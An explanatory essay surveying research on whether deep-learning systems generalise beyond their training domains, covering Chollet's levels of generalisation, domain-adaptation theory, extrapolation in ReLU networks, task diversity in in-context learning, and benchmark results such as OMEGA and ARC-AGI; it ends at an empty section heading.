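# Do deep-learning systems generalise within known domains but fail in unknown ones?

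## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Generalisation is a trained system's ability to handle inputs that its training data did not contain. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It produced the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. A domain is an area, such as chess or contract law, with its own objects, rules and useful methods. A common view is that deep-learning systems can handle new instances of a familiar kind of task but fail when the domain itself is new.

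François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes reasoning tests for AI, has helped develop one of the more careful versions of this view. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods can reliably automate a domain when the model's training text covers it well enough and it provides a signal that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests. They argue that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in a comparable way. If they are right, a model's competence ends roughly where its training coverage ends. What this rules out depends on what counts as a new domain, and on whether "fail" means never succeeding or merely doing worse.

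### Training and testing

A network usually starts with random weights. Developers run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. In the classical setup, training then stops, and the network handles each new input using the pattern it fitted to the training examples.

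A network that has only memorised its training examples will score perfectly on them and badly on anything else, so developers hold some data back for testing. A test is in-distribution if its data come from the same statistical source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The standard example of an in-distribution test uses a single collection of photographs, split at random into training and test sets. An ordinary test score measures only in-distribution performance unless someone has deliberately included test data from a different source.

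Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text from a collection that includes much of the public internet. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes later, it learns to imitate worked examples, such as a question with a written-out solution. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker rewards the good ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely, so no worked solution is needed. Researchers who study one of these stages compare the resulting model with the model before that stage, which they call the base model.

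Many of those comparisons use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually miss it at k = 1 but has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts. RL can therefore raise pass@1 a great deal without adding any problems to those the model could already solve by trying repeatedly. An experimenter who reports only pass@1 cannot tell whether RL has enabled the model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on those it could already solve.

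### Chollet's scale, and why bought skill does not count

The vocabulary of known and unknown comes largely from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which arranges generalisation in four degrees.

- No generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position meets nothing uncertain, so it has nothing to generalise to.
- Local generalisation. The system handles new points from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing a dense sample of examples. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in fresh photographs is at this level. It faces "known unknowns": its developers could not list the photographs in advance, but they knew what sort would come.
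- Broad generalisation. The system handles a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee would qualify.
- Extreme generalisation. The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met, or "unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains".

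In 2019 Chollet wrote that the deep learning of the day generalised at the local level, and that he knew of no example of extreme generalisation outside biology. The common view is in effect that deep learning cannot get beyond the local level.

Suppose an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and writes the method into a program. The program will solve puzzles it has never processed, but the engineer did the generalising. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, to situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, to situations new to both the system and the people who built it.

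Chollet's definition of intelligence reflects the same worry. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns its priors (the knowledge built into it) and its experience into new skill, over some range of tasks and allowing for how hard those tasks are to generalise to. Skill alone does not count as intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in more knowledge or supplying more data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with actions and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the closest match. With unlimited recordings of a video game, the table would play the game well, but its ability to generalise would still depend only on the matching rule, which more data would not change.

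OpenAI Five is a real case from the same period. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet grants that adding data is a fair strategy when the goal is skill at a particular task. The definition is useful for asking how a system will do on a new task, for which nobody has collected data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* still uses it, describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the rival definition, which is based on the share of economically valuable work a system can do.

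### Four ways for a problem to be new

Chollet's degrees rank systems, but an experimenter also needs to say exactly how the test problems differ from the training problems. The most convenient unit for this is the task family, a set of problems made from one template by changing its parameters. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of mathematics problems built this way. One of its templates asks for the number of paths across a grid from the bottom left to the top right, moving only right or up and avoiding blocked cells. The grid size and the blocked cells vary, while the wording stays the same. If τ is the template and θ is one choice of parameters, the family is the set of all problems x(τ, θ). A function δ(θ) ranks them by complexity, here by grid size. For a clean test of whether a model extends what it learned, an experimenter can choose a cutoff δ₀, train the model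 on problems with δ(θ) ≤ δ₀ and test it on problems with δ(θ) > δ₀.

A domain is a group of families that share objects, rules and useful methods. Its borders are partly a matter of choice. Sun and colleagues put greatest common divisors under arithmetic and polynomial roots under algebra, but one could just as well put both in a single domain, mathematics. This is one reason people can disagree about whether the same result shows that a model went outside a known domain.

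With these units the phrase "a new kind of problem" comes apart into four different things.

**New parameter values.** A model trains on counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon, and the test asks for the same count in a regular dodecagon. The dodecagon has 54 diagonals to the octagon's 20, so there is far more to keep track of, but a systematic count that works on one works on the other. Success on harder or larger members of a known family is exploratory generalisation. Even here the details matter. In an early experiment with visual puzzles, DeepMind's *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, networks did notably well on values lying between those they had trained on and much worse on values outside that range. (Changing a value is also different from changing which quantities are in play. Guo, Wildberger and Ha (2024), in *Out-of-Variable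 Generalisation for Discriminative Models*, study settings whose variables a learner has never observed together, which is a separate problem with its own name.)

A test of **new combinations** measures compositional generalisation, the ability to solve problems that combine skills found only separately in the training set. For example, one training problem asks for the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961, which is 329, and another asks for the real roots of a cubic polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The solution uses only skills from the training set, but the model has practised finding common divisors only with whole numbers and factoring only one polynomial at a time.

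**Unrelated domains.** A researcher trains a model on one domain, such as geometry puzzles, and then measures whether it has become better or worse at another, such as programming. The change in programming performance is called cross-domain transfer, and it can be negative. OMEGA doesn't test this, because all its problems are mathematical. Of the four, this sounds closest to the common view, but a pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of text about programming, so programming is unfamiliar only relative to the extra training.

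Transformative generalisation means dropping a method that no longer works and finding a different one. In one example, the model is trained to count the distinct five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural method is to split the words by their number of c's. Every word has at least one c, because there are only four other letters, and there are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, which makes 130. The test asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of c, a and b. Splitting into cases is no longer practical, because the number of cases grows with n. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, since only those use more copies of a letter than are available. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

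That last pair shows why dividing problems into known and unknown domains is too coarse. Sun and colleagues draw their transformative test problems from the same broad families as the training problems, so only the idea needed to solve them is new. A model might apply its existing methods successfully in a foreign domain and still miss the subtraction trick in a subject it was trained on. The small 2025 models that Sun and colleagues trained improved most on problems with new parameter values and barely at all on those that needed new kinds of solution.

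### A strong version and a weak one

The view also comes in two strengths. The strong version says that current methods cannot succeed in unknown domains at all. The weak version says that as problems get further from the training data, performance falls or success takes more resources. People easily switch between the two. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) makes the strong claim about one class of system, language models that only retrieve and interpolate, without adapting while they work. It writes that these models cannot generalise to tasks they have never seen, however elementary. It makes a weaker claim about the newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. It says these have limited ability to cover novel domains.

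A single system built by current methods would refute the strong version if it repeatedly succeeded in a domain that its training demonstrably did not cover, and did better than guessing or blind search could. Showing that the training did not cover the domain is difficult, because a defender can always argue that it must have, since the model succeeded. That argument makes the strong version impossible to refute, so the evidence that a domain is unknown must be established before the model's score is known.

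To refute the weak version, a system would have to solve problems equally well, with the same resources, however far they lie from its training data, with difficulty held constant. Difficulty matters because distant problems are often harder, and that alone may explain a drop in accuracy. Human solving times offer a rough control, but people also do worse on problems far from those they are used to. Chollet points out that people find near-optimal routes through a small set of points on a plane, but do worse than one of the simplest rules available when asked for the longest route. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Some version of the weak claim is therefore almost certainly true of every learner. It would be a finding about deep learning in particular if performance fell more steeply with distance than it does in people.

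### Unknown to which model?

In 2019 an engineer could usually inspect the training set and say what was in it. Outsiders cannot do this for a model trained on much of the internet and then by reinforcement learning on unpublished problems, and its developer may have trouble too.

The Foundation ran into this when it checked Google's Gemini 3 on its own puzzles, which are small coloured grids that a model receives as arrays of whole numbers. The prompt did not include the name of the test or the colour each number stood for, yet the model's written reasoning correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The Foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training. It also suspects more extensive training on the format, in which a developer has a model repeatedly invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning,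 producing millions of puzzles. The private test puzzles would still be unseen, but they would lie in a densely sampled region, so solving them would again be local generalisation. The colour code is good evidence that the model was familiar with the format, but much weaker evidence that it was trained this way, since it could have learned the code from public material about the puzzles.

So "unknown" describes how a problem relates to one model's history, and it comes in degrees. A card game invented last week is new to every existing model, but its turns, suits and bluffing are not. The degree is hard to measure. When designing its newest test, the Foundation considered two environments probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This method can compare two test items because the designers can write down their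 solutions, but nobody can use it to measure how far a test item is from everything a model has read.

### Knowing already, or learning on the spot

A model may succeed in a new domain because its earlier training was enough, or because it learned during the task. Zero-shot success means solving a problem with no examples, practice or feedback from the new domain, using only what is already stored in the weights. Test-time adaptation means that the system changes while working on the problem. In one form, test-time training, the system adjusts its weights using the few examples that come with each new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues credit this method for the top scores in their 2024 and 2025 competitions. Other systems keep the weights fixed and revise written notes or candidate programs, often with the help of a harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions.

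The common view developed around static networks, so anyone defending the strong version should say in advance whether "current methods" includes these additions. A zero-shot score depends mostly on what the training covered. Testing how well a system learns on the spot comes closer to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence, provided the tester counts how much experience the system needs.

The ARC-AGI-3 test does count experience, by scoring how many actions a player needs in small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. This penalises trying everything. In September 2026, six months after the test's launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with a harness that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. The count starts with the first move in each game, so it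 leaves out pretraining, which Chollet's full definition includes among priors and experience. Still, the result makes it very hard to defend a strong version of the claim that covers small unfamiliar worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call it AGI, noting that the games have closed-ended goals. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its next test will aim at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. The debate has moved from whether models can handle unfamiliar domains towards whether they can find new kinds of solution.

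## Why would a trained network fail outside its training data?

The usual reason to trust a trained model on new inputs is a theorem about sampling. Suppose the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and there are enough training examples for the range of rules the model could have learned. Then, with high probability, the model's error rate on the training examples will be close to its error rate on new ones. The proof depends on the shared distribution, so it guarantees nothing about data from other distributions. This is the basic theoretical reason to expect trouble in new domains, but it is a weak one, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will fail.

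### What survives of the guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when the distribution changes. In one of their examples, a company trains a spam filter on the email of its current users (the source) and then gives it to a new user, whose email is different (the target). Their theory treats these as two domains, which is a much narrower use of the word than "chess" or "contract law". Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that for every rule the filter could have learned:

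target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total any single rule can achieve when its error rates on the two sets of email are added together. The divergence, d, measures how much the old users' email differs from the new user's. Two rules that the filter could have learned may disagree more often about one set than the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of rules. Estimating d requires no labels, so an engineer can do it before the new user has marked any messages as spam.

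Suppose the filter misclassifies 2% of the old email, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best joint rule misclassifies 1% of the old email and 2% of the new, so that λ = 0.03. The bound on the filter's error rate on the new email is then 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.35. The engineer could expect an error rate of about 2% on the old email, but can only rule out one above 35% on the new. The error rate on the new email could still be as low as 1%, because by the definition of λ no candidate rule has error rates on the old and new email that add up to less than 0.03. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst pair of candidate rules, whether or not the filter learned either of them.

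For large networks, the full theorem's bound on the error is usually uninformative because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. The bound's sampling term depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. This dimension grows with the size of the network. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the sampling term alone exceeds 20.

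When λ is large, a filter that works well for the old users will fail for the new one. If the new user wants to read the newsletters that the old users marked as spam, no single filter can suit both. With λ = 0.40 and a source error of 0.02, the target error must be at least 0.38. A person who had seen only the old users' choices would do no better. When λ is small, some rule works in both domains, and success depends on whether training finds it.

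### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a fairly precise account of which rule training finds in one common type of network, built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is a flat line joined to a sloping one. A simple feedforward network of these units can only produce graphs made of straight pieces. Within the range of the training data, it can follow a curve closely by using many short pieces. Beyond that range, there are no training errors to correct, and the last piece continues in a straight line.

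The output of any such network must eventually follow a straight line, because it has a finite number of pieces. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, along directions leading away from the origin, and the R² (a measure of fit, maximum 1) was always above 0.99. They also proved a version of the result for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, and saw the same behaviour in experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates.

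Suppose a network has learned y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so beyond that point the network roughly follows the line y = 1 + 2(x − 1). It gives about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Testing the network on new values between −1 and 1 would not have revealed these errors.

By the same account, these networks can extrapolate correctly arbitrarily far from the training data if the true relationship is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more inputs) and the data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to negative values, the error outside the training data became much larger. A two-layer network whose units instead square their inputs extrapolates x² well, but a four-layer one does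 not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers.

This helps explain why graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points such as the junctions on a road map, can often handle maps much larger than those they trained on. Finding a shortest route involves repeatedly adding the length of a road to a known distance and then taking the smallest total. If the designer builds in the step of taking the smallest, the network has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues confirmed that such designs worked on maps of new sizes and with new distances. Chollet would give the designer some of the credit, because the designer supplied the step that the network would not have extrapolated. The theorem also does not cover transformers, the networks behind language models, because they multiply together quantities computed from different parts of the input.

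### Several rules for the same data

Several rules may fit even a large and varied training set but give different answers on other data. Xu and colleagues mention a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network can label every picture correctly by recognising either the animal or the sand. A test on held-back photographs from the same collection cannot show which of the two the network relies on.

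Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of it. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn whichever features are easier, such as a background or a texture, once those are enough to classify the training images. This is a reason to expect networks to fail on unfamiliar data even when they could have learned a rule that works there. It is less clear that the problem is specific to deep learning, since Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in animal psychology and education.

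The divergence in the spam-filter bound depends on pairs of rules like the camel rule and the sand rule, which agree on every training photograph. If they disagree on 30% of the pictures in a new collection, half the divergence is at least 0.30. A network that learned to recognise camels will still classify those pictures correctly, but one that learned to recognise sand will get 30% of the collection wrong. A few training photographs of camels on grass would count against the sand rule, which is one reason the variety of the training data can matter more than the amount.

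### Why "no free lunch" proves little

People sometimes argue from a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, that no learner can generalise to everything. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that a single algorithm cannot solve all problems well without strong assumptions. Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs, and the training set gives the correct labels for six. If each label is also yes or no, there are four ways to label the other two inputs. If all four are equally likely, every method of prediction gets one of the two right on average.

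The argument doesn't depend on how similar the unseen inputs are to the training inputs, and it applies to people as much as to networks. So it can't support the claim that deep learning in particular works in known domains and fails in unknown ones.

The no free lunch theorem also depends on treating every possible labelling as equally likely, and nearly all labellings are noise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list of labels is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. There are far fewer short programs than long lists, so fewer than one list in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list. The problems people care about are mostly among these rare compressible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. This seems right as a reply to the theorem,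 but it does not settle whether a particular new domain shares enough structure with a particular training set. To test that, experimenters need to control what the training set contains.

### How many tasks are enough?

Small transformers trained on invented mathematical functions offer one way to study this question. A transformer can learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each input is a sequence of pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers in x. The sum's coefficients are hidden from the model and change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work them out from the pairs to predict the next y. On unseen coefficients, the trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard formula for such problems, reaches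 zero error after 20.

That model saw new secret weights in every training sequence. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when training reuses a limited number of weight sets, each counted as one task. They used eight numbers per input, added some noise to y, and compared the transformer with two ideal strategies. The first stores the training tasks and averages over them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples. It is the best possible strategy on the training tasks but does badly on others. The second is ridge regression, a relative of least squares that works for any weights.

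With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had stored those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data from the same tasks made the model more specialised. Above it, more data made the model more like ridge regression, even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training error. Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of inputs, the threshold only roughly doubled, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the model can't have succeeded by having seen something close to every task.

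This is good evidence that networks do more than look up their nearest training example. But the new tasks were still linear problems with weights from the same distribution, so they were new parameter values in one task family.

### Does the general ability last?

Later theory suggests that the threshold also depends on the amount of training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a network stores its training tasks or uses a general method depends on a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Storing the tasks becomes more complex as their number grows, while the complexity of the general method stays the same. The simpler method has the advantage early in training. With enough data, the small gain in accuracy from storing the tasks can outweigh the added complexity, and the network's general ability then fades.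 With three adjustable numbers, their model predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training almost perfectly.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when a network learns a general method and when it learns a specialised one, using only the properties of the training data and no adjustable numbers. Their training documents come from a fixed set of topics, each with its own word frequencies. The general method is to count the words so far in the document, adding one to each count. The amount of training needed to learn it does not depend on the number of topics. The specialised method is to work out which known topic the document belongs to. Learning it takes roughly as many words of training text as the number of topics multiplied by the number of words in the vocabulary. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, that is about 16,000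 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each.

Between these two points, the transformer handles familiar and unfamiliar topics about equally well. Past the second, it improves on familiar topics and gets worse on unfamiliar ones. It still handles new documents on familiar topics, so at this stage it fits the common view of deep learning. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the decline on unfamiliar topics is inevitable as the training set grows, unless model size or training length is limited. The onset of the decline is delayed in direct proportion to the number of topics.

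That is hard to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, further training only helped. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) supports their finding. In its model, test error rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the decline in general ability would have come after the experiments ended, or that the networks were too small to store so many tasks. Raventós and colleagues did train a smaller model four times as long without seeing a decline, but they acknowledge that no finite run can rule one out. In all of these studies, more varied tasks make the general ability last longer.

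### Leaving the region of the training tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from the whole space of linear problems, but Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used only part of it. They treated each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions and trained models only on tasks from a cap around one pole. They measured the cap's size by the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 180° cap would cover the entire sphere. With caps up to about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where the secret weights are almost the exact negatives of those at the centre of the cap.

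A cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which makes the result seem less impressive, but the switch came at a similar angle in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%. The best possible strategy for the training tasks would never guess a task outside the cap, so the transformers did better on distant tasks by not fully optimising for the near ones. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks and found that, with too few, a model failed even on new tasks inside the cap.

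*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where the outer limit lies. It analyses a simplified transformer mathematically and finds that the model can solve any task in the span of its training tasks, meaning any task that can be built by scaling and adding them. For example, if some training tasks depend only on the first input and others only on the second, the model can handle a task that depends on both, but not one that depends on a third input. The span probably doesn't fully explain the limit for full transformers. Even a narrow cap on Goddard and colleagues' sphere contains tasks in ten independent directions, so its span is the entire space, but the models trained on narrow caps still failed.

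Training tasks can also vary in the wrong ways. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the test error of a similar simplified model. Adding more training tasks lowers the error when they vary mainly in the ways that matter for the test tasks, but can raise it when they vary mainly in other ways.

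### New kinds of function

All the tasks so far were linear or very simple. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of different kinds of function, then tested them on kinds they had not seen. The models were close to optimal on the kinds they were trained on. A model trained on both straight lines and waves could identify from a few examples which kind it had been given, and then fit it about as well as a model trained on that kind alone.

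When the examples came from a weighted average of a line and a wave, with both contributing substantially, the model's predictions were erratic, even though it had learned to fit lines and waves separately. The models coped with fairly rare wave frequencies but broke down at rarer ones. The training waves averaged one cycle per unit of x, and only about 100 in a billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may owe more to the coverage of the training data than to any broad ability to generalise.

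A later experiment suggests that the gap in training data can be quite small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained two small transformers on the same four waves. They added a fifth wave to the first model's training, and a single type of combination, a weighted sum of two of the four waves, to the second's. They then tested both models on six combinations that neither had trained on. With 31 to 40 examples to learn from, the average error was 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second. The first model had trouble because it had never trained on a task that required adding waves, not because the waves themselves were too hard. Training on one such sum carried over to most of the others.

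Goddard and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Yadlowsky and colleagues because the two studies tested different types of change. Every task on Goddard's sphere is linear, so a single method solves them all, and a model that has learned it can handle any of them. Yadlowsky's model had learned lines and waves separately and had no such method. This fits the idea that networks can generalise far from their training data when the same procedure still works, but perform poorly when they need a different one.

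The implications for large language models are less clear. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which reviews this literature, cautions that the results cover much narrower settings than in-context learning in general. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with LLaMA-3, a 2024 language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and after further training on the single waves it too did poorly on sums. But fitting curves to raw numbers is very different from the tasks that training on text prepares a model for. Nobody knows how to divide the text of the internet into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues point out, so we can't tell which side of their threshold a commercial model is on.

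## How well do models handle new values within a familiar kind of task?

Varied training data also help in settings much more complex than curve fitting, and video games were an early example. For years the standard test for game-playing networks was a collection of Atari games in which an agent kept meeting nearly identical situations, so it could score highly by memorising a route. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced an alternative called Procgen, a set of 16 simple games whose levels a program generates at random, so a tester can always produce levels that an agent has never played.

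Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Every agent trained for 200 million time steps, so only the variety of their training differed. Agents that trained on few levels nearly always did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, and closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the agents' scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set works as a kind of curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

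They also showed that testing agents on familiar levels can be very misleading. Some agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to start again from the first whenever they failed. In most games these agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so generalising to them is still in-distribution. A harder test is to train a model only on easy problems and then give it difficult ones of the same kind.

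### From easy problems to harder ones

Sun and colleagues ran this test with OMEGA, the collection of mathematics problems that includes the grid paths and the rectangles in an octagon. Its 40 templates cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles, and require about as much knowledge as a contest for strong secondary-school students. A program generates each problem and computes the answer. The researchers divided each template's problems into levels of complexity, using a measure specific to the template, such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters to arrange.

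Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2. They then compared its gains on new problems at those levels with its gains on harder problems from the same templates. On logic puzzles, where the model started at 30% accuracy, it gained 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 on the harder problems, so most of the improvement carried over. In geometry, where it started below 15%, it gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on the harder problems. The researchers suspect that pretraining had given the model too little experience of spatial problems, but they did not test this.

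For greatest common divisors, training on more levels did little to improve accuracy at higher ones. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% and left accuracy at level 5 at 3%. Training on levels 1 to 4 did not help at level 5 either, although level 5 was only one level beyond the training data. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for this problem, repeats the same step of dividing one number by the other and keeping the remainder, however large the numbers are. Either the model had not learned a method of this kind, or it could not carry one out reliably when it had to write out every step.

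A few months later the group moved on to programming with a collection of problems called DELTA, described in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). In one part of DELTA, the model reads a description of objects bouncing inside a polygonal box and has to write a program that calculates where an object will be at a given time. An established physics simulator supplies the right answers. These problems fall into six families: rotating objects, rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity, several boxes and several objects. Each family has five tiers of difficulty, which depend on factors such as the number of sides on the polygon and the speed of the objects.

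The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer and smaller model, on 1,000 problems from the lowest tier of each family, and rewarded a program only if it passed every test. The success rate barely changed for about 200 training steps, then jumped to about 70%. After training, the model solved 70–85% of new problems on the lowest tier, 50–75% on the next, 15–50% on the third and under 10% on the fourth. Before training, it had solved hardly any problems above the lowest tier.

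The numbers seem to support the weak version of the common view, but the higher tiers are also harder. GPT-5, a much larger model that did not have this training, solved about 80% of the lowest-tier problems with several objects and only about 10% of those on the third tier. So a good part of the small model's decline is probably due to the problems getting harder. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of distance from the training data, because difficulty and distance increase together.

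The choice of training problems also affects where the gains stop. *Frontier Learning* (2026) concentrates reinforcement learning on problems at the edge of what the model can currently solve. On a puzzle called Largest Island, a model with 7 billion weights kept improving for 500 steps and reached 84% on medium problems and 47% on hard ones. Other training methods levelled off after about 200 steps, at no more than 54% and 18%. This method looks like a good practical way to address the plateau in OMEGA. The result is weaker evidence about generalisation, because if the training problems get harder as the model improves, the hard problems are closer to the training data.

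### Why accuracy falls on longer problems

The leading models of early 2025 also did worse as OMEGA's problems became more complex. Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without extra training, using 100 problems at each complexity level. Accuracy fell from close to 100% at the lowest levels to near zero at the highest. When given up to 32 attempts at problems about distributing letters among containers, the models solved nearly all the low-level problems at least once, but none at level 6. One of these level 6 problems can be solved by tracking only 36 intermediate states, so the models did not run out of room to write.

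It is tempting to conclude that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond some level of complexity. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation. A transformer has a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. Raju and Netrapalli assume that these influences are always slightly wrong. The small errors add up as the text gets longer, but they have no visible effect until the total passes a threshold, at which point the model writes something incorrect. For repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, they derive this formula:

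accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong directions in which errors can push the output. The symbols γ and Γ stand for the incomplete and complete gamma functions. When q = 2, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

If q = 2 and r = 0.0001, the model gets 98% of tasks right at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400, even though its procedure and noise rate stay the same. This is a sharper fall than independent slips would produce. A model with a fixed chance of slipping at each step that also got 63% right at length 100 would get about 80% right at length 50 and 16% at length 400.

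Raju and Netrapalli used 200,000 prompts to check the formula on eight tasks with three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). It fitted most of the results very well, but some deviated from it systematically and in one case it failed completely. The good fits show that a steep drop in accuracy is not, on its own, evidence that a model lacks the right method.

Accumulated noise probably doesn't fully explain the OMEGA results, though. Sun and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, a problem with a standard step-by-step solution. From level 1 to level 7, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning to below 40%, while guesses about the answer made up a larger share. These percentages are approximate because another language model labelled the steps. The calculations that DeepSeek-R1 did write out were more accurate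 at the higher levels, so it seems to have abandoned the calculation on these problems before noise could make it fail.

Models can also fail to apply rules that they evidently know. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking short formal proofs. The models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step that they rejected when shown it on its own. More training examples of the rule might not help much in such cases, because the models lack consistency in using it.

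### The decline in newer models

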